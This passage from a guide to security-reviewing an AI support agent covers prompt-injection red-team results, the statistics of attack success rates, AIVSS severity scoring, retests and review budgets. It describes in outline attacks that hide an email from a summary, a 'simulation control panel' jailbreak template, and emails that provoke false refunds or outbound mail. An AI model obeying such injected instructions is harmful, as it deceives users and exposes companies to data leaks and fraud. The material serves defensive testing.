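Published accounts have a similar bias. Perplexity paid for the Comet test, and the post about it appeared ten months later with praise from Perplexity's head of security. The findings seem candid, but readers see only what the tester chose to publish about a client. Buyers should also ask what else a testing firm sells to the vendor. Schellman, for example, offers both red teaming and AIUC-1 audits.

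A narrow scope can be reasonable and still leave out a risk. In their test of the chatbot platform, Eykholt and colleagues excluded users who deliberately build malicious agents, because that wouldn't be a flaw in the platform. This scope may satisfy the platform's maker, but a company whose employees can publish agents on the platform still has to worry about malicious ones.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is an example of a broad scope. Anthropic says METR may examine records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are free to share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. The wider scope proved useful before the investigation had properly begun, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering records for METR.

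Few companies could get such terms from a vendor, but they can write some of the same ideas into an ordinary contract. The contract can allow the testers to report problems outside the agreed scope, require the report to list every exclusion on its first page, entitle the company's security team to the full version, and set a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

Suppose the company pays for the support agent's test and its security team picks the testing firm. The vendor lets the firm attack a separate copy of the agent, but not the servers that the vendor's customers share. This restriction is fair because an attack on those servers could affect other companies. However, the test then can't show whether one customer's data could leak to another through the servers, so the company asks the vendor for the results of its own latest test of them.

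## Reading the test results

An agent can behave differently each time it runs the same task, so a single attack attempt proves little. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* therefore advises running each prompt several times and reporting the risk as a probability, instead of taking the "found it, fix it" approach of ordinary penetration tests.

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. It depends heavily on who attacks, what they know and what counts as a success, so a rate without those details is hard to use.

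### The largest public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use business tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contains instructions for the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

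Most scenarios had two checks for success. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. Then a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the reply hid the attack from the user. Every score had to be above 7. Nine scenarios used only one of the two checks.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are 2025 models, most of them tested with reasoning turned off, so the figures are weak evidence of how an agent a company would buy today would perform.

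The success rate also depends on what counts as success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the check on its reply. A company that cares about the leak or payment itself, whether or not anyone notices, should use the higher figure. The choice of which attempts to count matters even more. Participants submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for judging, and the overall success rate is 12.8% for those but 3.2% for all attempts.

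The paper calls its rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off their filters. But the rates include clumsy attempts by beginners, so a skilled attacker may do better. In a separate Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, 4.7% of single "very strong" attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, about nine times the model's rate in the competition.

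Averages also hide weak spots. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, but participants still beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. For the support agent, the company should ask for a separate rate for each harm, such as opening the wrong record or requesting a false refund.

Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and its models did best. But the organisers hid the models' names from participants, which makes bias in the attacks unlikely. CAISI, the US government centre that helped with the analysis, also stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that every model failed at least once and that the models differed sharply.

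### Newer results

Dziemian and colleagues planned to update the results every quarter, but Gray Swan's news page listed no later prompt injection round as of August 2026. Developers have continued to publish results on Gray Swan's benchmark. Schneier reports in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that a single attack attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the newer Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported.

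Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates for attacks hidden in content that agents process: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol is the weakest by this measure but the strongest on Gray Swan's benchmark, where attackers succeed within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

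Test results also depend on how the attack reaches the agent. Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat. A vendor that quotes this kind of figure for a support agent may be quoting the wrong one, because attacks can also arrive in the attachments and customer records the agent reads.

### What repeated attempts add up to

Even a low attack success rate can be a problem if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, sending 200 emails to a support address costs almost nothing, and if each has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.

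If testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is about 1%, because at a 1% success rate, all 300 attempts would fail only about 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this bound when none succeeds, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario is an independent attempt, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3%. This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved.

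In practice, attempts aren't independent. The table compares published results with what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. The Opus 4.6 figures, from VentureBeat, are for an agent operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
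| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The real figures are all lower than predicted, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. For example, an agent that always fails in one scenario out of 20 and never fails in the rest has a single-attempt failure rate of 5%, but a hundred more attempts in any one scenario wouldn't change the outcome.

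Attackers who adapt can raise the success rate. Someone who finds wording that works half the time will reuse it, so their next attempt has a 50% chance of success instead of 0.5%. In the competition, successes against several models rose faster at some points, possibly because participants had found a good attack and were reusing it. One template, in which the attacker tells the agent that it is in a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

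The 63% figure therefore shows that 0.5% isn't negligible, but it doesn't predict what will happen to a particular agent. Likewise, an upper bound holds only for attackers like the ones in the test. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to attack an AI assistant failed. The shortcut gives an upper bound of 0.05%, but he points out that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

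Attackers can also build up to a request over several messages. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found that models ranked differently when tested over several turns than when tested with single prompts. Customers often send several emails about one ticket, so the support agent's testers should also try attacks spread over several messages.

### Scoring a flaw with AIVSS

A success rate shows how often an attack works, but not how bad the result is. To measure severity, security teams usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a software flaw from 0 to 10 by how easy it is to exploit and how much it harms the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. CVSS wasn't designed for agents, so OWASP has developed an extension called AIVSS. The latest version appears to be 0.8, dated March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces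 the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

AIVSS starts with the CVSS score and adds an uplift for the agent's capabilities:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds the scores for ten features of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working example exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for no or weak mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong.

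Suppose the testers find that a customer's email can make the support agent submit a refund request with a false but convincing reason, and that some employees approve it. They give the flaw a CVSS score of 6.0 and score the factors like this:

| Factor | What raises the score | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without a person's approval | 0.5: it sends replies alone, but refunds need approval |
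| Tools | Broad or powerful tools | 0.5: it can read and write, within narrow limits |
| Language | Ordinary text directly drives actions | 1: an email can trigger a refund request |
| Context | Many kinds of information drive decisions | 0.5: it uses one ticket and one customer's record |
| Non-determinism | The same input leads to different actions | 1: the same email works on some runs only |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why the agent acted | 0.5: the logs show actions but not reasons |
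| Persistence | Memory lasts between sessions | 0.5: memory lasts until the ticket closes |
| Identity | The agent can take on other roles | 0: it has one fixed account |
| Multi-agent | The agent depends on other agents | 0: it works alone |
| Self-modification | The agent can change its own prompts, tools or code | 0: it can't |

The factor sum is 4.5. The testers have a working attack, so the multiplier is 0.97 and the uplift is 4 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 1.75. The final score is 7.7 with no mitigation, 6.4 with partial mitigation and 5.2 with strong mitigation. AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS, so 7.7 is high (7.0 to 8.9), and 6.4 and 5.2 are medium (4.0 to 6.9).

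### How far to trust the score

The mitigation rating affects the score far more than any single factor. If two reviewers differ by one step on a factor, this flaw's score changes by about 0.2, but if they differ on whether mitigation is strong or absent, it changes by 2.5. No flaw with "strong" mitigation can score above 6.7, so one optimistic rating keeps even the worst finding out of the high band. OWASP tells assessors to assume no mitigation unless they can demonstrate that controls work, and "strong" requires controls that the company has validated under real operating conditions. The team that wants to launch the agent shouldn't decide this rating.

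With strong mitigation, the refund flaw also scores 5.2, below its original CVSS score of 6.0. This contradicts OWASP's description of the CVSS score as the baseline "risk floor", although a lower score makes sense if the controls limit the harm.

The project's contributors agreed on the weights rather than deriving them from incidents. OWASP calls the 0.67 a provisional value that it will adjust as companies report how well their mitigations work. It also warns that AIVSS scores, like the scores for whole agents, are useful for little more than ranking. A company therefore shouldn't average scores or treat a 9.7 as worse than a 9.4, since both are critical. OWASP is working on a decision tree to help companies act on the scores.

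Sorting findings by severity band may not help much in deciding what to fix first. OWASP rates ten example flaws, all without mitigation, and seven come out critical and three high, although their original CVSS scores ranged from 2.1 to 9.4. A company whose findings cluster like this needs another way to prioritize them.

The formula also leaves out the attack success rate. A flaw that attackers can exploit in nine attempts out of ten can get the same score as one they can exploit in one attempt out of a thousand, so the test report should give the success rate along with the score.

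Scores from different versions of AIVSS aren't comparable. *Beyond the Mandate*, an August 2026 analysis of a payment protocol for agents, uses AIVSS 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum. That version would give the refund flaw 5.1 without mitigation, compared with 7.7 under the current version.

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) argue in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* that different assessors can also read the same evidence differently. They propose fixed rules that turn evidence such as configuration files and scan results into risk levels. When they applied these rules to five open-source projects, strengthening some controls lowered the risk totals but left the worst risk unchanged. A lower total can therefore hide a serious, unfixed problem.

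### Fix, limit or accept

The company can sort its findings into three groups: "fix before launch", "limit the agent" and "accept". The AIVSS score helps order the findings within a group, but the group itself should depend mainly on whether the harm can be undone and whether a control outside the model limits it.

A finding belongs in "fix before launch" if a control that should have stopped the attack failed, or if the attack caused serious, irreversible harm. The success rate hardly matters for these findings. A leak of every customer record is unacceptable even if the attack works only once in a thousand attempts, because an attacker can keep trying.

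"Limit the agent" is for weaknesses in the model that the company can't repair. The company can narrow the agent's access, remove a tool, shorten the agent's memory or require approval. OWASP recommends this when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, as in its example of an assistant whose goal an attacker slowly changes. That flaw's score rises from 2.1 to 7.1, almost entirely because of the agent's capabilities. But this test can miss cases such as the refund flaw, whose uplift is smaller than its CVSS score even though it is caused by prompt injection, which the company can't patch.

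The company can accept a finding if the harm is small, easy to reverse and capped by an enforced limit. A named person still has to accept that residual risk as part of the release decision.

Here are four invented findings for the support agent:

| Finding | Result | Group | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When staff merge two tickets, the agent can open both customers' records | 20 of 20 attempts | Fix before launch | The database checks the customer again after a merge |
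| An email makes the agent request a refund for a false reason | 9 of 300 attempts; staff approved 6 of the 9 | Limit the agent | Staff see the original email and order history, and the agent can no longer write the reason |
| An email makes the agent send its writer a silly reply | 31 of 300 attempts | Accept | The support team checks a sample of replies each week |
| An email makes the agent write to an outside address | The agent tried in 12 of 600 attempts; the mail server refused every time | Accept | Keep the mail server's limit and repeat the test after changes |

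For the last finding, the report should give both the number of times the agent obeyed and the number of emails that got out. The first figure alone would look alarming, and the second alone would look perfect. The agent's 12 attempts show that the model can't be relied on, but the limit blocked all of them.

The company can claim at most partial mitigation for the refund flaw. The $2,000 daily limit held, but the approval step failed in six of nine cases. The flaw therefore scores 6.4. The company could claim strong mitigation only after a retest shows that staff catch the false requests.

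### What a retest must show

The size of a retest should depend on how often the attack worked the first time. The merged-ticket attack worked every time, so a few refusals from the database are good evidence that the fix works. The refund attack worked in only 3% of attempts. If the company changed nothing and the testers tried it 20 more times, they would still have a 54% chance of seeing no successes. They need about 100 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at the old rate.

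Even a working attack often needs several attempts. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had beaten, as many as half failed. An attack with a 50% success rate will fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time, so five straight failures are reasonable evidence that something has changed, while one failure isn't.

The testers should agree on the number of attempts beforehand and report every batch. Otherwise, a team could repeat a batch of 20 until one came back clean, which would take about two batches on average even if the flaw were still there. Clean attempts from before the fix don't count towards the new total, because the fix changed the agent.

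For each finding in "fix before launch", the retest should show that the control blocks the forbidden request even when a tester sends it directly, without the model. For each finding in "limit the agent", it should show that the harm stays within the new limit when the model follows the attacker's instructions. In the refund case, that means giving staff a mix of real and false requests and counting how many false ones they approve. The real requests are included because staff who know every request is a test will probably be more careful than usual.

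The testers should try variations of the attack and some ordinary tickets, and also have someone who knows about the fix try to get around it.

The retest has to use the same model, instructions, tools and permissions that the company plans to launch. The company can then save the attacks and run them again after each change. SC Media's *Inside the OWASP Agent Security Regression Harness Project* introduces an OWASP project for this kind of repeat testing, which lets companies define their own scenarios and check whether an agent fails against known threats. These checks can catch an old flaw that comes back, but finding new flaws still requires new attacks.

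## What the review costs and how long it takes

The support agent's review should take about 12 weeks and cost about $60,000 before launch, then $30,000 in each later year. Reviewing a low-risk agent might cost $2,000 and take a few days, while reviewing an agent that can pay suppliers might cost $180,000. The daily rates behind these estimates are fairly well supported by evidence, but the numbers of days and hours are mostly judgement.

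### What belongs in the budget

A full budget has seven lines:

- staff time for the risk assessment, the access review, the vendor check and the preparation of the test
- the external test
- the retest
- automated tools and model usage
- fixes
- a certificate or audit, if the company wants or needs one
- monitoring and retesting every year after launch

Staff time and fixes are easier to leave out of the budget than the external test, which comes with an invoice, because the company already pays the people who do that work. They make up more than a third of the support agent's budget. TrustedSec's *Red Team Assessment Pricing* describes the retest as "often overlooked". Model usage charges can also come as a surprise, because an automated test runs every attack against the agent and the model provider charges for all of it.

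Yearly monitoring and retesting is probably the most expensive item to leave out of the budget. For the support agent, two years of it cost as much as the review before launch.

### What the price evidence shows

The best evidence comes from public contracts, which commit firms to a price. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *Price List 8010B Cybersecurity Professional Services* lists the maximum hourly rates that 22 firms may charge the state's public bodies for penetration tests and security assessments. These range from about $120 to $498. For an organisation with 501 to 1,500 devices, the median maximum is about $225, or $1,800 for an eight-hour day. The department's guide to the contract, *8010B Cybersecurity Professional Services*, dates these rates from August 2026 and recommends asking several firms for prices, so actual bids may be lower.

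Those rates are for conventional testing. Some UK suppliers also publish prices for AI testing, which helps to estimate the extra cost. *G Cloud 14* (2026), one supplier's rate card for public bodies, lists AI penetration testing at £1,600 a day, a third more than the £1,200 for conventional penetration testing. Razorthorn Security's *Cybersecurity Consulting & Testing Pricing Matrix* (2025) lists AI red teaming at £1,000 to £1,350 a day, which is 11% to 17% more than penetration testing at £900 to £1,150.

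The choice of firm can affect the price more than whether the test covers AI. For conventional tests, QinetiQ (2024) charges £1,112 to £1,287 a day, and Somerford Associates' *GCloud 15 Price List* (2026) gives a rate of £1,480, which is more than Razorthorn's top rate for AI work. Prices also go out of date. *G Cloud 14* (2024), an earlier price list from the supplier that now charges £1,600 for AI testing, had no AI testing rate and a conventional rate of £1,000. The conventional rate rose by a fifth in under two years.

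Prices for testing a whole application vary even more than day rates. In Mississippi ITS's *RFP 4350* (2024), a contract run by the state's IT agency, one seller offers an application penetration test for $21,200 and another for $8,000. The sellers may well have different amounts of work in mind. At $1,800 a day, the first price would buy about 12 days and the second between four and five.

A UK government contract notice that DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial published in 2024, *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute*, lists a value of £150,000 for testing up to 20 applications a year. These are conventional penetration tests, even though the customer is an AI institute. If the £150,000 covers one year and the institute uses all 20 tests, each costs £7,500, or about six days' work at typical UK rates.

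Company web pages are weaker evidence, and most come from firms selling the service. Netguru's *AI Security Testing Costs Overview* is the most useful, because Netguru, a software developer, ran an open-source attack tool on its own AI sales agent. It estimated the cost at 5 cents per attack attempt, assuming that each attempt used 5,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that model providers charge for) at $10 per million. A run based on OWASP's list for agents made 10,500 attempts, which cost about $525 and took a little over two hours. The full runs all work out at about 80 attempts a minute, so Netguru may have calculated their durations too, rather than timed them.

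Toloka's *We red-teamed an AI agent in 4 hours* advertises a $720 test by freelance security specialists. The page mentions 302 specialists who matched its filters, but not how many took part. The testers attack the agent through its normal interface, making at least three attempts in each of eight categories. This could find an obvious weakness cheaply, but it can't show whether the payment system would refuse a forbidden request.

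TrustedSec's price range of $40,000 to $80,000 is for general red teaming at companies with 100 to 1,000 employees. Red teaming simulates an attack on the whole company, often including its staff, to test whether anyone notices and responds. TrustedSec recommends that companies that mainly want to find weaknesses start with a penetration test at $10,000 to $30,000, which is closer to what the support agent needs. Cabirou (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Cost & ROI*, gives a price range specifically for AI systems, but cites no source and runs a company that sells the service.

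The table ranks this evidence from most to least trustworthy.

| Source | Price | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina Department of Information Technology | About $225 an hour (median cap) | Conventional testing, travel included |
| DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial | £150,000 | Conventional tests of up to 20 applications a year |
| *G Cloud 14* and Razorthorn Security | £1,000–1,600 a day | One consultant testing an AI system, travel and tax extra |
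| Mississippi ITS | $8,000 or $21,200 | A conventional test of one application |
| Netguru (own estimate) | $273–1,239 a run | Model usage for 5,460 to 24,780 automated attempts, without staff time |
| Toloka (seller) | $90 per attack category | A few manual attempts through the normal interface, with a record of each |
| TrustedSec (seller) | $10,000–30,000 | A conventional penetration test lasting one to two weeks |
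| TrustedSec (seller) | $40,000–80,000, or $100,000 and more for the longest | General red teaming lasting two to eight weeks |
| Cabirou (seller) | AU$15,000–80,000 | AI red teaming lasting two to four weeks |

Certification is harder to price. A company that buys an agent usually doesn't need its own certificate, because the vendor pays for those it shows to customers. If a company does want one, Razorthorn charges £950 to £1,250 a day for advice on SOC 2, and *G Cloud 14* lists advice on ISO 27001 at £1,500 a day. Ten days of advice would cost roughly £10,000 to £15,000. The auditor's fee is extra, so the company should get quotes for both before it promises anyone a certificate.

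### The support agent's budget

The narrowed support agent is medium tier, which doesn't require outside testers, but the company hires some to cover refunds and record lookups.

| Before launch | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 120 hours at $100 | $12,000 |
| External test | 12 days at $2,500 | $30,000 |
| Retest | 2 days at $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Tools and model usage | | $3,000 |
| Fixes | 100 hours at $100 | $10,000 |
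| **Total** | | **$60,000** |

The $2,500 day rate is a little high but defensible. Adding the UK premium for AI work to North Carolina's median gives about $2,000 to $2,400. If one person does the testing, TrustedSec's range for a penetration test works out to $2,000 to $3,000 per working day. A private company without a state's buying power could easily pay $2,500.

The $100 hourly rate for staff time is less certain. Toloka puts an internal engineer's time at $1,000 to $1,300 a day, or at least $125 an hour, though Toloka has a reason to make in-house work look expensive. Outside help costs more. On North Carolina's list, the median cap for third-party risk work, which includes checking vendors, is about $200 an hour. In the UK, *G-Cloud 15 Pricing* (2026) lists a general security risk assessment at £975 a day.

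These uncertainties change the total only moderately. It falls to $53,000 if testers cost $2,000 a day, and rises to $78,000 if testers cost $3,000 a day and staff cost $150 an hour. The rest of the calculations use $60,000.

The 120 staff hours might divide like this:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Intake form and risk assessment | 12 |
| Access review | 40 |
| Data protection assessment | 16 |
| Checking the vendor's evidence | 20 |
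| Preparing and supporting the test | 20 |
| Reading the results and preparing the release decision | 12 |

Most of the 100 hours of fixes go on the changes from the access review. Perhaps 30 hours remain for whatever the test finds.

The testers could spend one of their 12 days setting up and mapping the agent, five on manual attacks on refunds, approvals and customer records, and three on the logins and interfaces around it. That leaves one day for checking the automated results and two for the report. Twelve days is about twice what AISI's contract seems to allow for a conventional application, which is reasonable because the testers also have to attack the agent.

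The $3,000 for tools would pay for five full runs like Netguru's. But an agent that reads long documents could use ten times as many tokens per attempt, which would raise the cost of a single run above $5,000. The team can estimate the cost in advance by running 20 ordinary tickets and looking at the bill.

Somebody also has to read the results. If the tool flags 1% of 10,500 attempts and each flagged attempt takes five minutes to check, the work takes almost nine hours and costs $875, which is more than the run itself.

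After launch, the company budgets $30,000 a year:

| Each year after launch | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing logs and a sample of replies | 3 hours a week for 50 weeks | $15,000 |
| External retest | 4 days at $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Tools and model usage | About five full automated runs | $3,000 |
| Staff time to run and read those tests | 20 hours | $2,000 |

The yearly retest is longer than the one before launch because the testers should look for new attacks as well as repeat the old ones. The automated runs are for changes to the model or tools. If the vendor replaces its model every month, five runs won't be enough.

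### A cheap review and an expensive one

The low-risk agent in this comparison drafts marketing text for a person to edit, and can't read anything sensitive. The high-risk agent approves invoices and pays suppliers from the company's bank account. All the quantities are assumptions, and the rates are the same as before.

| Before launch | Marketing agent | Support agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
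| Staff time | $1,600 (16 hours) | $12,000 | $30,000 (300 hours) |
| External test | None | $30,000 | $75,000 (30 days) |
| Retest | None | $5,000 | $15,000 (6 days) |
| Tools and model usage | None | $3,000 | $10,000 |
| Fixes | $400 (4 hours) | $10,000 | $30,000 (300 hours) |
| Independent audit | None | None | $20,000 (10 days) |
| **Total** | **$2,000** | **$60,000** | **$180,000** |
| **Each year after** | **$500** | **$30,000** | **$100,000** |

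The audit is priced at $2,000 a day because *G Cloud 14* lists technical auditing at £1,300, slightly more than the £1,200 for a conventional penetration test.

External testing accounts for nearly half of the $120,000 difference in review costs between the payment agent and the support agent. The payment agent can change more systems, and each one adds attack routes for the testers to try. They may need to check the bank connection, the supplier database, the purchase orders and the approval process, as well as combinations of all four. The company also has to build a realistic copy of these systems in which no money can move. TrustedSec says red teaming in regulated industries such as finance often costs 15% to 25% more because of the paperwork.

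The model itself hardly affects the price. The marketing agent and the payment agent might run on exactly the same one.

Reviewing the payment agent costs $100,000 a year: $40,000 for eight hours of log review a week, $25,000 for ten days of external testing, $20,000 for the audit, $10,000 for tools, and $5,000 for 50 staff hours spent on changes and on practising an emergency stop. For the marketing agent, somebody spends five hours a year checking that its access hasn't grown.

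### A 12-week calendar

Here is a realistic schedule for the support agent:

| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete the intake form and risk assessment; ask the vendor for its documents and for permission to test; ask at least two testing firms for quotes |
| 2 | Draw the data flow and start the access review; start the data protection assessment |
| 3 | Finish the access review; check the vendor's answers |
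| 4 | Start changing the agent's permissions; choose the testing firm and agree on the scope |
| 5 | Finish the changes; have the vendor set up an isolated copy; check that copy and run the first automated attacks |
| 6–7 | External test, with two testers working six days each |
| 8 | Read the report and sort the findings |
| 9–10 | Fix the findings and repeat the automated attacks |
| 11 | Retest |
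| 12 | Decide on release |

The work adds up to 220 staff hours and 14 days of external work, or a little over eight weeks for one person working full time. Much of the calendar time is therefore spent waiting, usually for someone outside the security team.

The vendor is the most likely cause of delay, since it has to answer questions, permit the test and supply the isolated copy, and a finding may later need a fix that only the vendor can make. Good testers may be booked up for a month, so the company asks for quotes in week 1, before it knows the exact scope. The support team can also cause a delay if it adds a tool halfway through the test, because the testers are then no longer examining the agent the company plans to launch.

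The company expects the agent to bring in $280,000 a year, so each week of delay postpones about $5,400. The $60,000 figure doesn't include this, partly because the company would spend some of the 12 weeks connecting the agent and writing help articles anyway.

Most published durations are sellers' typical figures, not measurements of completed reviews. TrustedSec gives one to two weeks for a penetration test and places the retest four to eight weeks after the first assessment. The calendar above allows four weeks before the retest, and allowing eight would extend it to 16 weeks in total. Toloka's four-hour figure comes from a completed project but covers little more than the attacks. A company that records when each stage starts and ends will have better figures of its own after a few reviews.

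The 20 hours of work needed to review the marketing agent fit into about three working days, while the payment agent's review could easily take five or six months.

### How to spend less without testing less

It is cheapest to narrow an agent's permissions before the test. Under the rule of thumb for tiers, the support agent as first proposed was high tier and would have needed an independent audit every year, costing about $20,000. Removing a tool also gives the testers less to check. In the earlier example, removing one of the two sending tools cuts the number of risky pairs of tools from six to three. If the company narrows access only after the test, it will have paid for testing routes that it then removes.

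Reusing an approved design saves work from the second agent onwards. Suppose the company next wants an agent for billing questions, and gives it the same kind of account, the same rule on the mail server and the same approval screen. The team still has to confirm that these controls work for the new agent, but doesn't have to design and build them again. That might save 40 hours of review and 50 hours of fixes, or $9,000. The saving applies only to the parts that are the same, so if the billing agent can also change a customer's bank details, the tool it uses to do that needs a full review.

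Automation is best for repeating known attacks. Running 1,000 saved attacks after a model change costs about $50 at Netguru's 5 cents an attempt, and a person only needs to look at the results that changed. Automation also makes good statistics affordable, since 3,000 attempts at one attack cost $150.

Companies that employ trained testers can use them for medium-tier agents, provided the testers are independent of the project. Twelve days of their time costs $9,600 at $100 an hour, instead of $30,000. Creating such a team makes sense only for companies with many agents. Cabirou estimates the cost at AU$50,000 to AU$200,000 and suggests it for companies with at least five AI systems.

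Getting more than one quote is also worthwhile. Mississippi ITS's *RFP 4350 Security Risk Assessment Services* (2024) requires the state's buyers to get prices from at least two sellers, and North Carolina allows only fixed-price work with a written scope. A private company can follow both rules. Every firm should receive the same scope, because otherwise the lowest quote may be for the least work.

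The company should have everything ready by the first morning of the test, because two testers who spend a day waiting for working accounts cost $5,000, as much as the whole retest.

### Savings that cost more later

Running fewer automated attacks saves little money and makes the results much less certain. Netguru cut one test from 12,600 attempts to 2,550, which lowered the estimated cost from $630 to $127. The saving of about $500 is a fifth of what one tester costs per day. The smaller test makes only 85 attempts for each type of weakness, instead of 420. If none succeeds, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3.5% instead of 0.7%, even on the generous assumption that the attempts are independent. Netguru also warns that smaller runs need more manual checking. They are still fine as a quick check after a minor change.

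Netguru also tried a small first run to find the weakest categories, then tested only those in depth. This is a sensible way to decide where to start, but the small run may miss a rare weakness, and nobody will then look for it.

Testing the agent only with simulated tools is another false saving. Netguru's published set-up includes a setting for "mock services", which presumably stand in for the outside systems. This is a safe and cheap way to see what the agent tries to do, but it can't show whether the real mail server would block the agent's email or the real payment system would reject its refund. The company relies on those controls, so the team needs to test them separately.

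Skipping the retest saves $5,000, but the company then has only the developers' word that the fixes work. In the support agent's case, the company wouldn't know whether staff now catch the false refund requests.

A crowd test like Toloka's has the same problem if it replaces the external test instead of preparing for it. At $720, it could be a good way to find the easy flaws first, so that the external testers don't spend expensive days on them. But three attempts per category would probably miss the refund attack, because it worked in only 3% of attempts.

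The weekly log review can reveal attacks that the tests miss, because the tests only cover attacks that somebody thought of beforehand. If a customer finds a different one, the log may be the only place where it shows up. The review takes three hours a week and costs $15,000 a year, half of the yearly budget, so it is the most tempting cut when nothing has gone wrong a few months after launch.

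## Weighing the cost against the risk

The company now has to decide whether the support agent is worth deploying given the risk that remains after the controls, and whether the review is worth its cost. The answers can differ, since an agent may be so profitable that it looks worthwhile even without a review, and a review can pay for itself by leading a company to drop an agent.

Suppose the worst plausible event is a leak of the customer database that costs $2 million, or $40 for each of the 50,000 records. The security team estimates that the agent as first proposed has a 5% chance each year of causing such a leak, and that the review would cut this to 2%. These figures, like the company's others, are invented.

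The expected annual loss is the yearly probability of an incident multiplied by its cost. Here it is $100,000 without the review and $40,000 with it. The agent would bring in $280,000 a year, so without a review the company could expect to keep $180,000. With the review it could expect to keep $210,000 a year after paying for monitoring, minus the one-off $60,000. On these figures the agent is worth deploying either way, so the case for the review depends on the loss it avoids.

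### The return on the review

Lecture slides by Moore (2012), in *Managing Security Investment*, set out the usual method. The benefit of a control is the expected annual loss without it minus the expected annual loss with it, and subtracting the control's cost gives the net benefit. Dividing by the cost gives the return on security investment:

return = (loss avoided − cost) ÷ cost

The review avoids an expected $60,000 a year. It costs $60,000 before launch and $30,000 in each year after that.

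| Period | Loss avoided | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $60,000 | $90,000 | −33% |
| Two years | $120,000 | $120,000 | 0% |
| Three years | $180,000 | $150,000 | +20% |

If the company expects to replace the agent within two years, this review loses money. Over three years it gains $30,000, but the narrowed agent may earn less than the original, and a drop of $10,000 a year would cancel the gain.

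The result depends even more on the two probabilities:

| Yearly probability of a leak | Loss avoided per year | Three-year return |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10% to 4% | $120,000 | +140% |
| Falls from 5% to 1% | $80,000 | +60% |
| Falls from 5% to 2% | $60,000 | +20% |
| Falls from 5% to 3% | $40,000 | −20% |
| Falls from 2% to 0.8% | $24,000 | −52% |

Nobody can estimate the chance of a leak to within one percentage point, and a difference of that size can turn a 20% gain into a 20% loss. The company can still calculate the break-even point. Over three years, the review costs an average of $50,000 a year, which is 2.5% of the $2 million a leak would cost, so it pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of a leak by more than 2.5 percentage points.

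### What breaches cost

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* puts the global average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, up 12% in a year and the highest on record. The US average is $11.5 million, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Security teams often quote these figures when they ask for money, and the support agent's review would look cheap in comparison.

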